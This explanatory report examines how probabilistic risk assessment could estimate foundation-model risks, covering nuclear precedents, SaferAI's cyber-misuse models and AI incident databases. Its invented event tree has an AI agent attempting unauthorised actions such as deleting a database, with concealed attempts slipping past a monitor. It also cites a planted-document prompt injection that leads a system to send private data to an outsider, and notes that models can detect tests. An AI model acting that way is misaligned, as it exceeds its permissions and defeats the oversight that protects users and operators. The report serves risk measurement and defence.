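# Standardised reporting of AI incidents and test results as data for estimating the risks of foundation models

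## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and what data does it need?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will do harm and how bad the harm will be. Analysts list what can go wrong, break each path to harm into steps, and give every step a frequency or a probability. The method was developed in the American defence, space and nuclear programmes, where the worst accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting past cases. Researchers are now trying to apply it to foundation models. These are general-purpose AI models, trained on broad data, that companies use to build chatbots, coding tools and software agents. One reason for this work is that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems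 in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the rules largely leave the method undefined.

A PRA mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers. Finding those numbers is harder, and much harder for foundation models, because records of AI failures are patchy and developers report their tests in ways that are difficult to compare. The numbers a PRA needs determine what better records would have to contain.

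### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

A definition in wide use comes from two engineers who worked on nuclear risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario yields a triplet of answers, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

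R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it gives a rare catastrophe and a frequent, smaller harm the same value. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both equal one expected death. They preferred to keep the scenarios separate and draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or more.

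They also distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger that exists whether or not anyone comes to harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowing boat than in a liner. Similarly, an AI agent's ability to delete files is a hazard. The risk depends on how often the agent deletes the wrong files, what safeguards could stop it and how valuable the files are.

This scheme also distinguishes frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the number of times a pump fails in a thousand starts, while a probability is a degree of confidence. An analyst who does not know how often the pump fails can still put a probability distribution on the failure frequency, and might be 90 per cent confident that the pump fails no more than once in a thousand starts. Good data narrow that distribution. To estimate how often an event occurs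 at a particular power plant, Kaplan and Garrick would use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to combine general knowledge of the machinery with the records of that plant and similar ones.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts lay out the scenarios in two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first event in a scenario, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scope PRA of nuclear power plants. It contains a simplified event tree for a large break in a cooling pipe. The tree branches on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactivity work, and whether the containment building holds. These four yes-or-no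 questions give sixteen paths. Many are impossible because none of the other systems can run without power, so the analyst removes them.

To find the frequency of any remaining path, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the way. Each probability has to be conditional on what has already gone wrong. If several paths lead to the same outcome, the analyst adds up their frequencies.

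A fault tree works backward from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. One such outcome is the loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on, so losing either is enough. If each has a failure probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is very nearly 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The branching continues downward until it reaches failures for which data exist. Fault trees thus supply the branch probabilities that event trees need.

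### Estimating an accident that had not happened

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Earlier attempts to estimate the risk of reactor accidents had failed. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, calls these figures "impossibly optimistic". The commission traced much of the error to common causes, which make several parts fail together. For example, a second pump adds no safety if the same mechanic has maintained both pumps wrongly.

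Rasmussen's team had data from some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, with no core melts. The team therefore built its estimate from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. The nuclear record was too short even for these, so the analysts borrowed rates from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, and specialists raised them to allow for radiation and hot steam. Most of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. To carry this uncertainty through to the result, the team used Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

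Operating experience of 200 reactor-years could hardly confirm or refute that figure. At a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts in that time is 0.01, and at a rate twenty times higher it is 0.2. In both cases, the most likely result is no melts.

After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common causes. They also found that readers could not follow a calculation through the report, which had severely hampered peer review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI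 and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which also drew on critiques from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, concluded that the probability estimate was most likely too high, by a factor of 12, and that the margins of error were too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks as a more important danger than engineers had assumed. But Bartel recounts that operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed, and the team's trees did not include that sequence.

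Lewis and colleagues thought the method sound wherever analysts had adequate data or enough expertise to supply credible judgements. One member of the group, F. von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown. Where data were lacking, the group advised analysts to use the trees to map accident sequences, state the limits of their knowledge, and give only bounds for what they could not quantify. That advice is useful for AI, where data are scarcer than any Rasmussen had.

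### An example with an AI agent

A small event tree with invented numbers shows what data the method needs. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a foundation model with tools for acting on a computer, for a million sessions a year. In 1 session in 10,000, the agent attempts an unauthorised action, such as deleting a database. A monitor, a second program that checks actions before the agent carries them out, misses 1 in 10 of these attempts. Of the attempts it misses, 1 in 5 does damage.

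1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 attempts
100 × 1/10 = 10 missed attempts
10 × 1/5 = 2 harmful events a year

The million sessions are the exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. Dividing the number of harmful events by the exposure gives a harm rate of 2 per million sessions. Each of the 2 harmful events is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. The other 98 attempts are near misses, events that could have led to harm but did not. The monitor stopped 90 of them, and the other 8 got past it but happened to cause no harm.

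An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under stated conditions. Incident reports, evaluations and experts can each supply some of the numbers:

| Number | Invented value | Incident reports | Evaluations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a year (exposure) | 1,000,000 | No; the company's usage logs hold it | No | A rough guess |
| Sessions with an attempt | 1 in 10,000 | Only if they cover near misses | Yes, with enough runs on realistic tasks | Weakly |
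| Attempts the monitor misses | 1 in 10 | Poorly; an unnoticed miss leaves no report | Yes; testers can plant attempts | As a stopgap |
| Missed attempts that do damage | 1 in 5 | In part; they show the harmful cases | In part, in a copy of the real system | Often the main source |

Two incident reports a year are consistent with many combinations of attempt rate and monitor miss rate. An agent that made an attempt in 1 session in 1,000, under a monitor that missed only 1 attempt in 100, would also produce 10 missed attempts and 2 harmful events. The company would want to know which combination it had, because a monitor that misses too many attempts needs a different fix from an agent that makes too many. The monitor's log would distinguish the two cases, since it would show 990 blocked attempts in this case and 90 in the earlier one. The log would not show the 8 harmless misses, so somebody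 would have to search the sessions for them.

Evaluations are most useful for estimating the middle steps of the chain. With these numbers, a tester would have to run an average of 10,000 sessions to see one attempt and 500,000 to see one harmful event. To measure the monitor's miss rate, the tester can write 200 unauthorised actions by hand, run them through the monitor and expect about 20 misses. The agent's own attempts may not resemble these planted actions, so the miss rate is of little use without a description of how the tester wrote them.

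The last number depends largely on matters outside the AI system, such as whether the database had a back-up, what it was for, and how soon anyone noticed. An engineer who knows the company's systems may estimate it better than a test could.

### Three kinds of input and their weaknesses

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, sort the inputs to AI risk models in much the same way. Experimental data come from evaluations, benchmarks and simulations. Historical data come from incident reports and other observations of real use. Expert data are specialists' estimates, preferably gathered through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities.

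The workshop's participants found fault with all three kinds of data. Benchmark results can show that a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to how often anyone will use it to do harm. Models may reach the maximum score or detect that they are being tested, and developers have no common template for reporting results. Incident records are a skewed sample because developers tend to publicise successes and stay quiet about failures. The records often lack detail about which tools or abilities the AI system used, and it can be hard to tell how much of the harm was caused by the AI and how much by a person. Experts are expensive to consult and prone to bias. They also need data to calibrate their estimates, so elicitation cannot replace the other two kinds of data for long. Jackson and colleagues attribute the present reliance on experts partly to evaluations that do not measure what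 a risk model needs.

Reactor analysts used the same mix of evidence, combining pump records from elsewhere, laboratory experiments on melting fuel, and specialists' adjustments for steam and radiation. Probabilistic risk assessment suits foundation models less well, for reasons that more data would only partly address.

The list of scenarios for a foundation model has no natural boundary. Rasmussen's team could argue that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, and then work backward through the ways fuel can melt. With a foundation model, there is no single event that every large harm requires. People use the model for tasks its developer never considered, and Jackson and colleagues observe that its failures are hard to list in advance. Some harms also involve attackers who, unlike reactor components, change tactics when defenders do.

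The steps are also likely to be correlated. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current AI risk models treat such parameters as independent. Modelling the links is laborious because 5 parameters form 10 pairs, and 10 parameters form 45. Ignoring them can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that in the agent example 20 of the 100 attempts are well concealed. The monitor misses half of those and catches all the rest, so it still misses 10 attempts in 100. Suppose too that, if nothing stops them, concealed attempts do damage half the time and plain ones 1 time in 8, so the average across all attempts is still 1 in 5. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average damage rate gives 2 harmful events per 100 attempts. The true figure is 5, because all 10 missed attempts are concealed and half of those do damage.

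Finally, foundation models keep changing. Kaplan and Garrick answered critics who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of by proposing to add an "other" category to the list and estimate its frequency like any other, using the years in which no such scenario had occurred as evidence. For reactors, those years come from machines of much the same design. But a developer may replace a foundation model or give it new tools within months, and a year without unforeseen incidents from the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

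## How do current AI risk models get their numbers?

Most of the numbers in current AI risk models are expert judgements. Experts base these partly on crime statistics, surveys and test results, but those sources seldom supply a value that analysts can use directly. How much the sources contribute varies by method and by parameter.

### PRA for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed a method for searching widely for serious dangers and sorting them roughly by size. The assessor starts from a taxonomy of hazards with four categories: what the AI system can do, what it knows about sensitive fields such as biology, what it can access, and which parts of society or nature it could damage. Each category branches into individual hazards. The assessor takes one at a time, supposes that it reaches the highest plausible level while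 everything else stays the same, and asks what new harm becomes possible.

The assessor traces a path between each hazard and the harm it could cause, working either forward from the hazard, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system answers questions using a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system retrieves it during ordinary work and then forwards private data to an outsider.

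The assessor gives each scenario a level of severity and a level of likelihood. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the likelihood calculation as a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Tests can inform the first term. The second depends on what attackers want and the third on how well victims defend themselves, so the assessor estimates both mostly by judgement. Observations from earlier use of similar systems can help, but Wisakanto and colleagues recommend incident collections mainly as a source of ideas about what could go wrong.

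With so little data, they ask for likelihoods in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to a narrower one. If an assessor knows the second and third terms only to within a factor of 10 each, the product could fall anywhere within a factor of 100. That is precise enough to rank a likely catastrophe above an unlikely minor harm, but not to tell whether a new safeguard has halved the risk.

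### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

AI developers publish safety policies with thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyber attacks and found many only weakly connected to evidence. Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, where uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI. The policy does not specify how much uplift is meaningful.

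One proposal is to use a Bayesian network to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities depend on which. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that point to it. New evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others according to Bayes' theorem.

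Jackson and colleagues' case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. A miniature version with invented numbers shows how such a network works. Suppose an analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that a new model gives phishers serious help. Of the models that do, 90 per cent pass a certain test, but so do 20 per cent of the models that do not. If the new model passes, the chance that it gives serious help rises to

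(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

Suppose also that 4 per cent of phishing messages succeed with serious help and 1 per cent without it. The expected success rate is then 0.66 × 4% + 0.34 × 1%, or about 3 per cent, up from 1.9 per cent before the test. This would exceed a regulatory limit of 2.5 per cent. But if 60 per cent of the unhelpful models also passed the test, the estimate would be only 2.2 per cent, below the limit.

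The analyst learns from the test only that the model passed. An experiment with volunteers might provide the 4 and 1 per cent figures. But to learn how often unhelpful models pass, the analyst needs a set of models whose effect on real attackers is already known. Without one, an expert has to guess. Jackson and colleagues want benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) and other evaluations to inform the probabilities in the network, but they do not propose a single definitive threshold.

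### SaferAI's method

The research organisation SaferAI, where most of the team behind *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* works, has carried the arithmetic further. Its method multiplies four factors:

annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts first choose scenarios and break each one into these factors. They then estimate a baseline, the value of each factor if attackers get no real help from AI. Next they choose risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that they can use to infer the factors. They ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise, then combine the answers into a distribution of annual damage.

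Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They listed combinations of attacker, target and technique, then worked with four security specialists to narrow the list to realistic attacks in which they expected AI to help. In the simplest scenario, an amateur uses phishing to divert invoice payments. Other criminals steal data with purchased passwords, sell passwords they have stolen, flood websites with traffic, or use ransomware against small or large companies. State-backed attackers sabotage small or large electricity networks, and the most capable steal weapons designs.

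The team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as entering a network or moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. For the baseline, the analysts drew on case studies and on figures from security companies, government agencies, the police and the trade press. One specialist then reviewed each baseline model.

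For the risk indicators, the team examined two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team ranked its tasks with the help of a language model.

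The experts had to imagine an attacker whose AI could solve a given task and every easier one, but real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best agent with published results had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The analysts added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, before the total exceeded 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so the analysts treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of them.

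Some factors had no suitable benchmark. The team doubted that either of its two benchmarks had much to do with the size of ransom payments. It linked payment size to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen a gang's bargaining position.

### One ransomware scenario in numbers

Murray and colleagues published the full baseline for one scenario, in which a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom to unlock them and keep the copies private. The gang is an affiliate of a larger criminal group that supplies the ransomware.

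| Factor, without AI | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Records and surveys, joined by assumptions |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgement between three rough calculations |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | As wide as 20% to 90% for a single step | Judgement on nine steps, informed by surveys of companies' defences |
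| Damage per success | $815,000 | Recovery $0.3m to $1.5m; ransom $50,000 to $400,000 | Industry surveys, with adjustments |

The analysts based their estimate of the number of gangs on a report that LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had 193 affiliates at its peak. They assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three leading operations and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40 per cent of those gangs attack companies of this size, 40 per cent both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent break in through software flaws, which leaves about 10 that do all three.

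The second 40 per cent came from a source that reported how often attackers use an additional form of extortion. Other sources reported data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases, which is a related but different quantity. If the analysts had used 83 per cent, they would have counted 19 gangs and nearly doubled the final risk estimate.

The number of attempts was even harder to estimate. A calculation from staff time gave 150 a year, one from known successes gave 350, and one from how often a gang needs a payout to stay together gave 400. The analysts chose 200, giving the most weight to the estimate from staff time.

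The result of the middle calculation depends heavily on whether the records count people or gangs. Police and industry figures suggested roughly 3 to 6 successful attacks a year per affiliate or convicted individual. The analysts assumed 3 to 4 per person and a 10 per cent success rate, which gave about 35 attempts per person and 350 for a gang of ten. But elsewhere the study counts an affiliate as a whole gang. If all the figures described gangs, the same arithmetic would give about 35 attempts per gang instead of 350. A count of failed attempts would resolve this uncertainty, but the analysts could not find one.

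For the chance of success, they multiplied the probabilities of nine steps, each on the condition that the step before it had worked:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

The 0.50 is the chance that the gang gets its malicious code to run. The analysts had a survey suggesting that about half of companies had advanced detection software, but no figures on how often that software stopped a gang like this one. Small errors compound when so many probabilities are multiplied together. If every probability were a tenth higher, the product would be 2.4 times as large.

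Damage came closest to a recorded value. A survey put recovery costs at about $650,000. For the ransom, the analysts estimated an average payment of $550,000 and assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The total is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to incomplete records of attacks. Criminals mostly publicise successful attacks, victims hide attacks or never notice them, and data on how often each step succeeds are rare. Reports of failed attacks that identify the step that failed would provide direct evidence about the two weakest factors, the number of attempts and the chance of success.

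### Nine experts and five simulated ones

To estimate how AI changes these factors, the team ran a Delphi study, a form of expert elicitation in which specialists make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50 judgements, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each judgement included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's article *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

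The team lacked the resources to repeat this for the other eight scenarios. It used simulated experts instead, prompting Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The analysts combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the values in each run from one expert chosen at random. This preserves any correlation between an expert's estimates, since an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the rest.

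The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the experts also disagreed on substance. Some argued that AI would create few new gangs because the main obstacle to becoming an affiliate is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without an affiliation, using old, freely available ransomware code.

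If experts allow for disagreement, they should give wider uncertainty ranges when their estimates are further from the group average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average had a mean of 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

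On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound in the model, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges and sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI. They are cheap, but they differ most from human experts on the factors the humans are least sure about.

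With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the ransomware scenario was $103 million a year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. AI could still have made a difference in the first case, even though $103 million is close to the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline comes from a single multiplication, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. The team measured uplift by comparing averages.

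By that measure, AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. None of the four factors drove the increase in all seven. The risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes that pull up an average. At least part of the fall therefore came from the estimation procedure, so the fall is only weak evidence that AI hinders state espionage.

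Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and suggest that comparisons of direction and relative size are more useful. Even these comparisons depend on strong assumptions that defences stay the same as AI improves and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, as if its safeguards had failed.

### Would a direct question do better?

A commenter on SaferAI's article, Fabien, argued that the team should show experts the AI model and ask them for the median annual damage. Experts who know a model well have far more information than two benchmark scores provide. Fabien doubted, for example, that one could learn much from such scores about the likely impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

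His main objection was that a fixed product of four factors can't account for how people react to attacks. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will launch many more of them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these reactions.

SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. It also cited a standard textbook, *Uncertain Judgments*, which points to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. The team conceded that these studies were old and might not apply to its models, and that combining the narrow answers could lose any accuracy gained. It also wanted to know where the risk came from, so that defenders could decide what to fix, and a single total would not show that.

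SaferAI had also said that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that joins the steps, and that disagreement is hidden because the organisers chose the model. SaferAI answered that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It hopes to use both approaches and check one against the other, but hasn't had the time and money.

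Neither side could cite a direct test on AI risks. Fabien's case is strongest where attackers and defenders react to each other, and SaferAI accepted that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static. But splitting the estimate into factors makes it easier to use better records if they become available. An analyst who obtains a reliable count of attempts can replace the experts' guess with it and keep the other factors unchanged, which isn't possible when an expert estimates only the total damage.

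### Biology, loss of control and automated systems

The risk from cyber attacks is comparatively easy to estimate because attacks are common and their damage can be measured in money. Biological attacks are rare, although Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. They also describe work by Halstead and Righetti, who start from a hypothetical test result, such as AI raising the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Halstead and Righetti then estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. A trial with students could measure the 10-point increase, but estimating its effect on the chance of an epidemic relies on judgement.

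SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often give their best guess at a probability when evidence on AI catastrophes is missing. He proposes that analysts also use ways of expressing uncertainty that do not require such a guess.

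*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a simpler model for organisations that automate their work with AI. Expected loss is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the severity of the harm. An organisation could estimate all three from its own records if it logged exposure and near misses.

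## What do the existing collections of AI incidents contain?

Analysts who cannot see a company's logs mostly depend on public collections of incidents, which editors, researchers and software assemble from news stories and other published reports. These collections describe many ways AI systems can do harm. But none of the five covered here records exposure, and few entries explain which safeguard failed or worked.

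### Five collections and what they count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records harms and near harms from reports that the public and specialists submit. By September 2026 its numbering had reached incident 1,697 and report 7,977, since one incident can have many reports. Editors check whether a submission describes an event already in the database. The database covers all kinds of AI, not just foundation models. Additions that month included a medical transcription tool that put a false claim of drug use in an Australian patient's record, and two American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track partners. Police had arrested one of the officers in 2022, so the number of entries added in a year is not the number of events that year.

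The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). It held about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. The OECD defines an incident as an event that led to harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so, which is a wider category than near misses. Entries from 4 and 5 December included a speech on AI risks by the head of MI6 and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars, neither of which could serve as an initiating event in a risk model.

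AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies) began as a private project in June 2019, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors work by hand from public sources. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used 2,034 of its incidents from May 2023 to June 2026.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify each incident in AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. It adds no events of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. The newest collection covers only AI agents and similar systems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection's 487 records and compares its fields with those of the other four collections.

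| Collection | Size | Source of reports | Unit counted | Duplicates | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident numbers up to 1,697 | Submissions, largely news | Event with harm or near harm | Editors check | Harms; autonomy and causes only in optional schemes |
| OECD AIM | About 19,660 | News | Incident or hazard | A language model compares summaries | Harm, severity, people affected, country; no required field for how the system failed |
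| AIAAIC | 2,034 from May 2023 to June 2026 | Public sources | Incident or controversy | Editors curate by hand | Risk, harm, sector, system; no required field for how the system failed |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 | AIID | AIID incident | Same as AIID | Cause, type of risk, severity for 13 types of harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | 17 kinds of source | Event, campaign or vulnerability | A curator merges them | Mechanism, autonomy, safeguards, outcome; many values unknown |

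The choice of collection greatly affects how many incidents a study finds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the same three collections, removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, less than half the number of entries that AIM alone held three months later.

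Entries also differ greatly in scale. In December 2026, AIM listed one incident about a South Korean student who used AI to cheat in school exams, and another about AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

### How the OECD sorts the news

AIM starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one, GPT-4o, checks the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to fill in the harm type, severity and other fields.

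To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing events with the summaries most similar to the new one's and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belong together. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A case that returns to the news when it reaches court could therefore count twice. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. On 4 December 2026, AIM had two entries for the fall in Bitcoin's price below $50,000 amid fears that AI would break its encryption.

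Some labels are doubtful too. AIM classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped it before the victim lost any money. The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, so this looks more like a hazard. The OECD's account of its method does not report how often the models agree with human coders.

### Rating harm with a language model

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the first version of the MIT tracker, which sent two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the risk. In the second, it rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents.

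For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then resolved their disagreements. Their initial agreement on severity was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The pilot also compared eight language models with the reviewers' final answers, and several matched or beat 0.31 on severity. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five classifications.

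This is a weak test of the model. The team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. The comparison was also easier for the models because they were compared with answers that two people had discussed, which contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt. When reviewers often disagree with each other, a model can match them and still give unreliable ratings.

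Other comparisons gave similar results. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average kappa of 0.69 with human raters on injuries from self-driving vehicles, compared with 0.56 among the humans, though this is based on only a few pairs of raters. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified how organisations and authorities respond to AI incidents. Two annotators checked a sample of 300 records, and the language model agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other.

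Coders seem to agree more on the kind of harm than on its severity. Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between Claude Opus 5.5 and a human on labels such as the type of risk and the organisation involved. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, agreement between human coders was 0.73 on the category of harm but 0.58 on whether an incident carried a worst-case risk. The two studies used different measures and incidents, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

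The tracker's severity ratings would be awkward to use in a risk model even if everyone agreed on them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has five ordered levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A rating of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a rating of 2, and an average of the two has no clear meaning. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident whose reporter never asked about financial losses gets the same rating for financial harm as one that caused no losses.

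### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry because the general collections seldom record how agents fail. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. A curator reviewed possible duplicates and merged 115, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

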